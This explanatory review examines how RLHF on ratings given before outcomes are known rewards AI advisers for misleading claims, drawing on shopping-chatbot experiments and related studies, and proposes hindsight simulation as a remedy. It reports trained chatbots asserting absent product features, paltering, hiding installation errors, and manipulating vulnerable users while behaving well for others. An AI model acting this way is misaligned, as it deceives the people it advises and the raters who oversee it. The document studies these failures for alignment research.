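# Human ratings that reward misleading AI claims about outcomes, and simulated hindsight as a remedy

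## Rating advice before and after its consequences

Companies that build AI advisers commonly train them on ratings. A person, or a model standing in for a person, rates the adviser's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more frequent. Most of these ratings come before anyone knows how the advice turned out. Suppose a shopper asks a store's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture standard, and the chatbot replies that the cheapest of three sets qualifies. The shopper sincerely gives the conversation five stars and buys the set, which turns out not to be 8K. The conversation still counts as a success in training.

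The example is invented, but it closely resembles a dialogue recorded by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), who trained small language models as shopping assistants. They published the work in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026 as *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the remedy they propose. In the dialogue, two televisions, at $1,438 and $1,860, had 8K resolution, while the listing for a $1,010 set gave no resolution. The chatbot recommended the $1,010 set as the most affordable one with 8K, and the model playing the customer chose it.

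Their starting point is that the value of advice lies in what the user then does and gets. They write the user's utility as

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the user does at that time, and r is how much the user values the combination. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less. The sum starts when the conversation ends and runs long enough for the consequences to arrive. Someone who rates the advice as the chat closes has seen almost nothing of what the sum contains. Parts of the rating may concern courtesy or clarity, which the rater has already experienced. The part about whether the advice was any good is a forecast, even if the rater does not think of it as one.

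### How ratings become behaviour

Developers usually train models on such judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. A rater, either a person or another model, then compares two outputs, such as conversations with two different shopping assistants, and picks the better one. The rater's choices become the training signal.

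To learn from these choices, developers need an assumption about how choices relate to value. The common one goes back to a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β(R(a) − R(b)))

The left side is the probability that the rater picks output a over output b. R(a) and R(b) are the returns of the two outputs, meaning each one's total value to the rater. β is always positive and measures how closely choices follow value. When β is near zero, choices are nearly random, and when it is large, the rater nearly always picks the better output. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With β set to 1, two equally good outputs are each picked half the time. An output that is one point better is picked about 73% of the time, and one that is three points better about 95%.

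Nobody observes R directly, so developers estimate it with a reward model, a network that takes an output and returns a score. They adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, which means minimising the average of −log σ(score of the winner − score of the loser). A pair's term in this average is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner two points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the winner two points below. In the second case, fitting pushes the two scores back towards the rater's order.

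The reward model then replaces the rater, because having people judge every new answer during training would cost too much (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). In the last step, developers train the policy, the model that writes the answers, to score highly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) works online, with the policy writing new answers during training and the reward model scoring them. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the stored pairs, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

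*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier result that if raters see everything and choose according to the formula, unlimited comparisons determine R up to an added constant. Adding a constant does not change which policy is best, so under these ideal conditions the loop would find the policy that the raters really want.

The formula's weak point is the return, R, because a rater who is unsure what an output is worth can only compare expected values. Lang and colleagues therefore replace each return with its expectation under the rater's beliefs. Standard RLHF then recovers that expectation instead of the actual return. The fitting procedure works the same way when those beliefs are mistaken, and more comparisons make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

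### Foresight and hindsight ratings

A rater gives a foresight rating before the consequences of the output are known, and a hindsight rating after seeing a consequence, real or simulated. Experimenters usually call foresight ratings immediate feedback. In the formula, a foresight rating compares the utilities that the rater expects at the end of the conversation, while a hindsight rating compares utilities given what followed.

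Silver and Sutton (2025) draw nearly the same distinction for a different purpose in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They use "prejudgement" to mean an expert scoring an AI's action without seeing its consequences, and contrast it with grounded rewards, which measure the action's effects. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe on paper, or somebody can bake the cake and report whether it tasted good. The taster's report is also a human judgement, but it is grounded because it comes after the cake is baked and is based on the result. Silver and Sutton worry mainly that prejudgement limits an agent's capability, since the agent cannot discover a better strategy if its raters fail to appreciate it. Liang and colleagues worry about the opposite error, in which raters approve of advice that deserves no credit.

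Raters who are asked to think about the long term probably predict the consequences of advice better, but they still haven't seen those consequences. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) asked raters to imagine someone following the advice consistently over the next few months. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had raters rank responses twice, once by what the person seeking advice would most want now and once by what would help that person make progress. Separating the two rankings is useful because what comforts people often differs from what helps them, but the paper describes the longer-term help as "anticipated rather than observed".

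Commercial systems collect foresight ratings on a large scale. ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down without first trying its advice, though some may try it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added these ratings as a reward signal. The updated model became sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and impulses. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

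OpenAI withdrew the update and, in its withdrawal notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in its feedback. By August, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company described work to measure long-term usefulness, not just whether a user liked an answer in the moment. It also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits provide later evidence about the product, but they don't show whether its advice worked. A person can come back every day to an adviser whose recommendations have turned out badly, especially if they never connect the bad results to the recommendations.

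### Why a rater can be wrong

A rating can be a bad training signal because the rater did not see what the AI did, did not know the relevant facts, or wrongly predicted the consequences. These problems often occur together but need different remedies.

Lang and colleagues study AI conduct that is hidden from users. In their simplest example, an AI assistant installs software for a user, and the installation fails. The assistant can leave the error message on the screen or redirect it where the user will never see it. A user who takes a clean screen as a good sign prefers the run with the hidden error, and RLHF then trains the assistant to hide errors. The failure had already happened when the user compared the runs, so a complete record of the commands would have exposed it.

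Honest ratings can reward mostly failures when customers cannot see the outcome. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models handle airline and retail requests from simulated customers, then trained them each night on the conversations that a separate model judged successful from the customer's last reaction. The customers could not see the database that recorded whether the agent had done the job. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said nothing more was needed. Only 20% of the conversations accepted for training had in fact succeeded. Kongsilp found that the judging model had interpreted the reactions correctly and that the customers were sincerely grateful. A better judge of reactions could not have identified these failures, because the customers did not know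 about them.

A separate problem is that raters who see the whole output can still lack the facts to judge it. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, which they could consult. After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but the share of their wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The correct answers were fixed throughout, so the raters didn't have to predict anything, and they could have caught the errors with more time or an answer key.

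*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that students distinguished a reliable AI adviser from an unreliable one more clearly when they learned the correct answers. Students discussed five reasoning questions with an adviser that the researchers had instructed to argue for particular answers. The adviser was right on all of the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. When students learned the correct answer after every conversation, they rated the always-wrong adviser at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and the always-right one at 4.1. Without the correct answers, the ratings were 3.9 and 4.5, and the difference was not statistically significant.

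Behaviour on the fifth question followed the same pattern. Students who had seen the answers adopted the previously wrong adviser's position 61% of the time and the previously right adviser's 95% of the time. For students who had not seen the answers, the figures were 89% and 90%, respectively. These figures come from two experiments run at different times, but Jones and colleagues later assigned students at random to see the answers or not, and again a good track record helped the adviser only when students could see it. Telling people the correct answer after they have acted is a limited form of hindsight, and here it accounted for most of the difference in how students treated good and bad advisers.

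A rater can see everything the AI did, know the relevant facts, and still mispredict the outcome, just as someone who knows a great deal about baking may read every line of a cake recipe and still be wrong about how the cake will taste. Liang and colleagues' work centres on this error. They distinguish perceptual uncertainty, which concerns what the rater can observe, from predictive uncertainty, which concerns what happens next, and they argue that RLHF can go wrong through either. The two look alike in the formula because the rater's belief replaces the true value in both cases. But the value of advice also depends on what the user decides to do with it. The false claim about the television does most of its damage by leading the shopper to buy, whereas the hidden installation error did its damage whatever the user thought of it.

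The television example also shows why misprediction overlaps with missing facts. The television's resolution was already fixed at the time of the conversation, and in the experiments the chatbot had the table of product features but the shopper did not. The shopper predicted a good purchase because they lacked a fact. Checking the specifications would have prevented the mistake, and so would delaying the rating until the television was in the living room. Delaying the rating works in more cases, because it also applies to the cake example.

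But waiting is slow, and it means letting real people act on bad advice so that a model can learn from the results. To avoid this, Liang and colleagues propose hindsight simulation, in which a model simulates the user's decision and its outcome, and the rater sees the result before rating the advice. Rating advice by its results may also move training away from producing an approval-directed agent, which takes the action its overseer would rate highest and pursues no goal of its own. Does showing raters the outcome first remove the reward for misleading claims, and what does it reward instead?

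## Why rating a forecast rewards overpromising

A foresight rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, and the adviser's own words help form that expectation. Liang and colleagues model this formally, which lets us work out when a false promise scores better than an honest answer.

### The foresight value

When the conversation ends, the world is in some state s, which includes the televisions' actual resolutions and the fact that the shopper has not yet bought one. The shopper also has an internal state z, which is mainly beliefs but can include mood and attention. The shopper's later actions depend on z, and those actions together with s determine what the shopper gets. Liang and colleagues write EU(s, z) for the expected utility from that starting point, which is the discounted sum U averaged over the possible futures.

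The shopper does not know s. They can only average over the states they consider possible, weighting each by the probability they give it, b(s | z). The result is the foresight value:

V(z) = Σₛ b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

The internal state z appears twice in this formula. It belongs in EU because advice should change what people do, and a shopper who has learned which set has 8K will choose better. The problem is that z also appears in b, where it changes how good the shopper thinks a given purchase will be without changing the television itself. A chatbot can therefore raise V by changing the shopper's beliefs, even if the shopper doesn't end up with a better television. A separate evaluator would not solve this, because the evaluator's beliefs also come from the conversation.

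In Lang and colleagues' model of hidden conduct, by contrast, utility is settled by the end of the episode and doesn't depend on what the user decides later. They also assume that the rater's observations depend only on the state of the world. This excludes an AI that simply tells the rater things are going well, so the model doesn't cover a shopping adviser, which only tells people things.

### When no television qualifies

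In one of Liang and colleagues' dialogues, a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution. None of the three options had it, but the chatbot trained on foresight ratings said that two of them did.

The experimenters' measure of true utility gives 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a set that fails the requirement. A set that meets it earns the price of the cheapest qualifying set divided by the price paid, so the cheapest right choice scores 1. After an honest answer the shopper buys nothing, expects 0 and gets 0. Now suppose the chatbot says that the cheapest set has 8K, and the shopper believes this with probability q. The purchase then seems to be worth

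q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−1) = 2q − 1

which is above zero whenever q is above one half. At q = 0.9 the shopper expects 0.8 from a purchase whose true value is −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β set to 1, a rater comparing the two conversations would pick the false one about 69% of the time. A rater who knew the resolutions would pick it about 27% of the time.

If q is below one half, the shopper buys nothing and expects 0, as after an honest answer. On this scoring, a false "yes" sometimes rates higher than an honest answer and never lower, unless the rater also marks the chatbot down for seeming dishonest. Liang and colleagues' five-point satisfaction scale includes such a penalty, with the lowest grade reserved for misleading or incorrect information and the highest for clear, accurate help. But raters who cannot see the product data can only grade how accurate an answer seems, so a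 false answer can get the top grade if they believe it.

### Training needs no intent to deceive

The chatbot does not have to want the sale, or even represent what the shopper believes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result about flattery and agreement that applies to any behaviour. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(λr) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and λ measures how hard training pushes towards reward and away from the starting model. If a fraction p of the starting model's answers show some behaviour, training changes that fraction by

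p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(λr) over answers that show the behaviour, m₀ is the average over those that don't, and Z is the average over all answers.

Suppose the starting model gives a false "yes" in 10% of cases where no television qualifies, and that a false "yes" earns 0.8 while an honest answer earns 0. With λ at 5, training raises the share of false answers in these cases to about 86%. The model's answers already varied before training, and training made the ones that happened to raise q more common.

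People disagree about whether to call this deception. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) speak of a model's "effective intent", which they infer from the outcomes it prioritises. They contrast this with the view that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. The argument that ratings reward overpromising holds on either view.

### Other ways to raise belief

Training rewards the chatbot for raising q, no matter how it does so. Liang and colleagues call the resulting pattern "positive illusion", which covers inventing or exaggerating good points and leaving out or playing down bad ones.

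A chatbot fabricates if it says that a 4K TV has 8K resolution. It exaggerates if it promises a full 8K picture from a TV that accepts an 8K signal but displays it at lower resolution. It can also praise the screen size without mentioning the resolution, which the shopper is left to assume. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* gives the example of an assistant that says a fund has historically shown strong returns but doesn't mention its high risks.

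Some claims go beyond the evidence. In another of the shopping dialogues, the chatbot said that all three televisions could play 3D films, although the listing for the cheapest had no information about 3D. The claim might have been true, but the chatbot had no grounds for its confidence.

Checking each sentence against the product table would expose the fabrication but not the paltering. A foresight rating rewards both equally if they raise the shopper's belief by the same amount.

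### Would a wary rater discount the promise?

A rater who knew how the chatbot had been trained might stop believing it. Economists study this situation as cheap talk, which *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) defines as communication that affects people's payoffs but is costless and not directly verifiable. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) explains that when the sender's and receiver's interests diverge, classical theory predicts "babbling", in which the messages carry no information. A sensible receiver then ignores them, so the chatbot gains nothing by overpromising.

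Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and how the environment works, and updates by Bayes' rule, the value the rater assigns to the policy equals its true value, on average. For example, suppose a qualifying television exists for 30% of shoppers and the chatbot says "yes" to everyone. An informed shopper sets q at 0.3, expects −0.4 from buying, and so doesn't buy, for a payoff of 0. An honest chatbot does better, averaging 0.3, because it earns 1 from the 30% of shoppers it can help and 0 from the rest.

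I think this is the best objection to the argument, but it needs a rater whose beliefs keep up with the policy.

 Lang and colleagues themselves call their assumptions unrealistic, and ordinary RLHF breaks them.

Usually, raters judge conversations with an early version of the chatbot, and the reward model fitted to their choices stays fixed while the policy changes. The claim rates in *Machine Bullshit* allow a rough calculation of the effect. If we assume that the requested feature is present, absent and unlisted equally often, and count an unlisted feature as absent, the probability that the feature is present when the chatbot says "yes" is about 0.73 before training and about 0.39 afterwards. The fair reward for a "yes" is 2q − 1, where q is this probability, so it falls from 0.46 to −0.22. A reward model fitted at the start would still give about 0.46. The result depends heavily on the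 unlisted features. If half of them were present, the probability would fall from 0.81 to 0.56, and a wary shopper would still buy.

Developers can collect new ratings and refit the reward model, but this does not always help. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that each round of standard training treats the current reward model as fixed, ignoring how the policy's answers will change the next one. A human seller may avoid overpromising because customers will trust them less next time, but standard training gives the policy no such incentive. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting answers can reinforce those errors. In small simulations, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true utility.

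Raters may also trust a chatbot because earlier versions were honest. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a reliable history and a good reputation can make cheap talk credible. However, an update can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing its name. Knowing a sender's incentives does not always lead receivers to weigh its messages correctly either. Both cheap-talk papers cite experiments in which receivers gave biased messages too much weight, though the second also cites receivers who discounted them too heavily.

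Raters' beliefs about an AI affect their ratings. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities changed which behaviour they preferred, and that simple priming could shift those beliefs. They studied beliefs about capability, not honesty, but their findings suggest that a warning could make raters more careful and reassurance could make them less careful.

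To learn how much to discount promises, raters must also see some of them fail. The students in Jones and colleagues' study, for example, judged their advisers better once they learned the correct answers. But claims about a career course or a retirement fund may take years to check, and by then the AI has long since been trained on the ratings.

Suspicious raters can also reward the wrong behavior. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful software installation leaves no message in the log. A rater who suspects that the missing message hides a failure prefers a run with a long, detailed log, even though they would rather not read it, so the AI learns to produce long logs. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. Similarly, a shopper who doubts every "yes" gives too little credit to honest answers.

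Developers could instead leave the raters as they are and correct for their beliefs during training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases where standard RLHF had failed, and the corrected training found the best policy in three. But they had to specify the rater's beliefs exactly, which a follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), describes as unrealistic for actual people.

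### Where the incentive is weak

Overpromising earns a higher rating than honesty only when the truth is disappointing or unknown. If the cheapest television has 8K resolution, saying so is honest and earns the highest rating.

The incentive is weaker when the honest answer includes a good alternative. In the dialogue with the $1,010 and $1,438 televisions, an honest chatbot would recommend the $1,438 set, which had 8K. Suppose a rater reads both recommendations and believes with probability q that the cheaper set also has 8K. To the rater, buying the cheaper set seems to be worth 2q − 1. The $1,438 set is worth 1 if the cheaper one lacks 8K, and 1,010/1,438, or about 0.70, if both have it. The rater therefore prefers the false claim only if q is above about 0.87. The false claim does more harm in those cases, because the shopper ends up with −1 instead of 1.

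Some ratings involve little or no forecasting. Someone who asks for a limerick has already read it when they rate it, and a shopper who can see a product's resolution on the page will not believe a false claim about it. Automatic checks, such as tests that run a piece of code, don't depend on the rater's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a reward based on such a check still favours bad answers, someone has specified the check wrongly.

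Their formula also implies that training has little effect on behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. But this effect grows with stronger training. If the starting model gives a false "yes" once in a thousand cases, then with the same rewards as before, training raises that rate to about 5% when λ is 5 and about 75% when λ is 10.

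## Evidence that immediate ratings train misleading advice

Liang and colleagues tested whether trained models respond to an incentive to overpromise. They simulated three advice services, in which a chatbot helps people shop, choose a restaurant or pick an online course.

### The simulated services

Each service covers ten categories, such as televisions and laptops in the shop. For each conversation, a program picks a category and describes three options, each with a price and eight features. Every feature is present, absent or unlisted. For example, a television might have 8K resolution, only 4K, or no resolution listed. Eight such features allow 3⁸, or 6,561, different descriptions per category.

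Only the chatbot sees the feature table. The customer has one absolute requirement, which the chatbot learns only in conversation. In some scenarios the customer can see the prices, and in some they also want the cheapest option that qualifies. The chatbot is instructed to help customers decide, using only the three options on offer, and has no instruction to maximise sales.

The advisers were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, open-weight language models from Meta with about seven and eight billion parameters. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the user and the rater. As the user, it talked to the chatbot, reasoned about the conversation and then bought one of the options or nothing. As the rater, it compared conversations with two stores' chatbots and picked the store whose service it found more satisfactory. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each task. They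 trained on 10,000, validated on 1,000, and tested the chatbots on 1,200 further scenarios.

Liang and colleagues scored the results with the true utility described earlier, which runs from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. They rescaled the five-point satisfaction ratings to the same range. In the first version of the paper, which has the same main results, they marked down expensive purchases only when the customer wanted a low price.

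### Higher ratings, worse purchases

After training on immediate feedback, Llama-2-7B received nearly perfect ratings but produced poor results for its customers. With PPO, the online method, the average rating reached 0.97 (about 4.9 on the five-point scale), while true utility ended at −0.71. With DPO, which learns from stored comparisons, the average rating was 0.95 and true utility was −0.51.

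Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, and each scores −1. An average of −0.71 therefore means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought a product that lacked the feature they had called essential. The minimum for DPO is 51%.

If the three states of a feature are equally common and an unlisted feature counts as missing, a customer who picked an option at random would average no better than −0.33. By this measure, the PPO chatbot's customers did worse than chance. Either the chatbot steered them towards unsuitable options, or fewer than a third of the options in the test scenarios were suitable. Saying "yes" to everything would not explain the result, because it should leave customers about as well off as a random choice.

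The size of the gap between rating and utility is hard to interpret, because the rating measures the service and utility measures the purchase. The trend is clearer, with ratings rising and true utility falling as training went on. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern in the shop and when Liang and colleagues trained it to recommend restaurants and courses.

### Why online training may do worse

PPO's ratings were only 0.02 higher than DPO's, but its true utility was 0.20 lower, a statistically significant difference. PPO also showed a larger gap between rating and utility than SimPO, another offline method. Liang and colleagues do not explain these differences, but the way the methods work suggests a reason.

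DPO has little opportunity to reinforce a kind of false claim that appears in few of its stored conversations. Under PPO, the chatbot can generate such claims during training. When a more confident version of "yes, it has 8K" scores slightly higher, the next update makes it more common, and further updates can build on it. The reward model is also likely to be least accurate on answers unlike those it was fitted to, and PPO gradually moves the chatbot towards such answers.

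It is also possible that the PPO runs moved the chatbot further from its starting point. Each method has a setting that limits this drift, but the same value may not limit it equally in both. Separating these explanations would require comparing the methods at equal drift.

### Effects outside the shop

Training on the shop task also affected the models' performance on unrelated tests. HaluEval tests whether a model can spot made-up information in a piece of text. After training on immediate ratings, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.50 on question answering and from 0.58 to 0.51 on summaries, and barely changed on dialogue. The trained models also did worse than the untrained ones on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common falsehoods.

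These results are weaker evidence than the shop results. HaluEval has yes-or-no questions, so guessing gets about half the answers right, and the untrained model did only slightly better than that. A chatbot that had developed a habit of answering "yes" could lose those few points without becoming less truthful in general.

### What the chatbot knew when it said "yes"

Purchase scores don't show whether the chatbot had the right information when it gave bad advice. In *Machine Bullshit* (July 2025), Liang and colleagues tested this by making three versions of each of the 1,200 shop scenarios, 3,600 in total. The versions differed only in what the chatbot knew about the cheapest option: the feature the customer wanted was present, absent or unlisted. They chose the cheapest option because customers would be happiest to hear that it qualifies, and so most disappointed by an honest "no". Another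 model then classified each reply as a yes, a no or uncertain.

The results for Llama-3-8B were as follows, with uncertain replies making up the rest of each row:

| Feature in the chatbot's information | "Yes" before training | "Yes" after | "No" before training | "No" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Unlisted | 20.9% | 84.5% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

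The bottom row is the most damaging result. The chatbot had information that the television lacked the feature, but after training it still told the customer about two-thirds of the time that the television had it.

The table also shows how reliable the chatbot's answers were. With equal numbers of each case, the share of "yes" answers that were justified was 87.5 / (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8), or about 73%, before training and 97.8 / (97.8 + 84.5 + 67.9), or about 39%, afterwards, as reported earlier. A "no" remained reliable. When the chatbot said "no", the feature was known to be absent 75% of the time before training and 79% after. But it said "no" in only 11% of conversations after training, down from 27%.

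Liang and colleagues summarise the table with Cramér's V, which measures how closely two sets of categories are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Cramér's V between the truth and the chatbot's claim fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

They also conclude that training amplified false claims more when the feature was unlisted than when it was absent. Whether this holds depends on the measure. The odds of a false "yes" rose about 21-fold for unlisted features and 16-fold for absent ones, and the rise in percentage points was also larger for unlisted features. But the rate of false "yes" answers roughly quadrupled for unlisted features and grew almost sixfold for absent ones. Because false claims increased for absent features too, the effect did not require missing information.

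### Confused or indifferent?

A chatbot could give false answers because training had damaged its ability to read the product table. To check, Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about each claim and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, p. They compared this with what it told the customer, y, which is 1 if it asserted the claim and 0 if it denied it. Their "Bullshit Index" is

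BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(f(1 − f))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the claims it asserted, and μ₀ is its average belief in those it denied. σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, f is the share of claims it asserted, and r is the ordinary correlation between belief and assertion. An index near 0 means the model's statements closely follow its beliefs, and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated to them. A model that consistently contradicted its beliefs would also score near 0, because the formula ignores the sign of r. This fits the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth, since a liar must keep track of the truth to contradict it.

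Training on immediate ratings raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The model's answers to the multiple-choice questions changed much less than its statements to customers. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly lost its commitment to reporting what it knew about the products, rather than become confused about them.

The index can't distinguish complete indifference from a lower bar for saying "yes". Suppose a model starts asserting everything to which it assigns a probability of at least 10%. Its statements still depend on its beliefs, but f goes up and √(f(1 − f)) shrinks. In the controlled cases, the share of "yes" answers rose from 40% to 83%. A rise of that size in f would lower r by about a quarter if everything else in the formula stayed the same. The distinction matters little to the customer, because in both cases the chatbot says "yes"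 when it has good reason to think the answer is no.

### Misleading without a false statement

Liang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3-mini label replies for four habits: empty rhetoric, weasel words such as "may help", unverified claims, and paltering (misleading with true statements). In the shop, training increased paltering by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, and the other two by less. They then tested the trained model beyond shopping, on 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, and each habit rose by only 8% to 10%.

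These labels are less reliable than the "yes" and "no" counts. When people labelled replies for the same habits, their agreement was only slightly above chance, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's labels matched the human majority 70% to 90% of the time.

To estimate how much each habit hurt customers, Liang and colleagues fitted a linear regression:

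Y = β₀ + β_E·E + β_W·W + β_P·P + β_U·U + ε

Y is the customer's true utility, and ε is the part of Y that the labels don't explain. E, W, P and U stand for empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering and unverified claims. Each is 1 if the reply contains that habit and 0 if it doesn't. The variables were also centred, which doesn't change the four coefficients. So β_P is the difference in utility between replies with and without paltering when the other three labels are the same.

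The coefficient for paltering, β_P, was −0.49 before training and −0.89 afterwards. An unsuitable purchase scores 1 less than buying nothing, so after training, paltering in a reply was associated with a loss almost as large as that from one bad purchase. The coefficient for unverified claims barely changed, from −0.58 to −0.53, and the coefficient for weasel words went from −0.15 to about zero.

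The regression does not hold the products constant, though. A chatbot has more reason to palter when no option qualifies, and then the customer can't score above 0 whatever the chatbot says. If training concentrated paltering in these cases, β_P would become more negative even if each misleading reply did no more harm than before. The coefficient is good evidence that paltering became more strongly associated with bad outcomes after training, but weaker evidence that paltering caused all of the difference.

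### Evidence from other groups

All of these results come from one research team and one family of tasks. Other groups have found that training on human approval can make models misleading, but most of their experiments don't involve forecasts.

Wen and colleagues, who had found that people accepted more wrong answers about long passages from their trained models, ran a second experiment with computer programs. They rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each programming problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although barely more were correct, and their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The programs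 had become harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Because a program is already right or wrong when someone rates it, this experiment is evidence that raters miss errors, but it doesn't test whether they mispredict consequences.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) seriously criticize the passage experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that it cut the stories to about 482 tokens during training. In roughly 86% to 88% of the examples, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story at all, so it had no way to check whether an answer was correct. Training therefore couldn't teach the model to answer correctly and could reward it only for sounding right.

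When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore depended on the older model or its prompt as well as on the missing text. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges.

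Wen's team defend both choices in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They point out that truncation is common in popular training software. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long article either. However, the original paper presented its training as standard practice, and Chandna and colleagues note that it mentioned neither choice.

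This dispute affects the shopping results only in part. The shop chatbot had the full product table, so truncated input can't explain its false claims. But its rater was as badly informed as Wen and colleagues' reward model. Whether that is realistic depends on who gives the ratings. A company that pays people to rate conversations can show them the product table, but a customer who rates a chat before the television arrives doesn't know whether the chatbot's claims are true. Chandna and colleagues similarly doubt that the experiment shows much about training with paid raters, but accept that optimising for users' own feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems.

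*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and others, 2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everyone else, so a developer who checked average behaviour could easily miss the problem. Much of the learned behaviour was telling people what they wanted to hear or lying about past events, such as whether a booking had gone through. The experiments therefore support the general claim that user ratings can teach deception, but provide little evidence about forecasts.

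In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write competing sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who chose between the pitches, and El and Zou trained the models on the versions that most customers preferred. After training, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original ones 56% of the time.

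El and Zou report that misrepresentation increased by 14% for Llama under their more elaborate training method and by as much as 57% for Qwen. But the underlying rates are tiny, rising from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches for Llama and from 0.91% to 1.43% for Qwen. With 1,024 test products, that is roughly three extra misleading pitches for Llama and five for Qwen, which could easily be chance. In their simulated social media task, disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts for Qwen but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama.

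These effects are far smaller than those in Liang and colleagues' shop, perhaps because a seller can make a pitch more attractive without lying. A seller describing a watch case can choose what to praise, whereas a customer who asks whether a television has 8K wants to hear one particular answer. El and Zou's customers also never received the product, so the study measures persuasion and not how well anyone's predictions matched what they got.

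OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, described earlier, is the only one of these cases to involve a commercial system with real users. The case mainly concerns flattery and validation, which users enjoy immediately but which can lead to bad advice.

### How far the shopping results carry

The direct evidence about forecasts therefore rests largely on Liang and colleagues' simulations. Their advisers were small models from 2023 and 2024, and stronger models could turn out to be more or less misleading. Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that if a model almost never makes false claims before training, the ratings have less to amplify. But a stronger model may also be better at finding true statements that mislead, which are harder to catch than false ones.

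*Machine Bullshit* also tests larger commercial models, but without training them on ratings. When the models were instructed to serve both the user and a company with conflicting interests, unverified claims rose by about 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Having GPT-4o-mini reason before answering increased its paltering by 11.5%. These results suggest that larger models of that generation were still susceptible to pressure to mislead, but they don't show how training on immediate ratings would have affected them.

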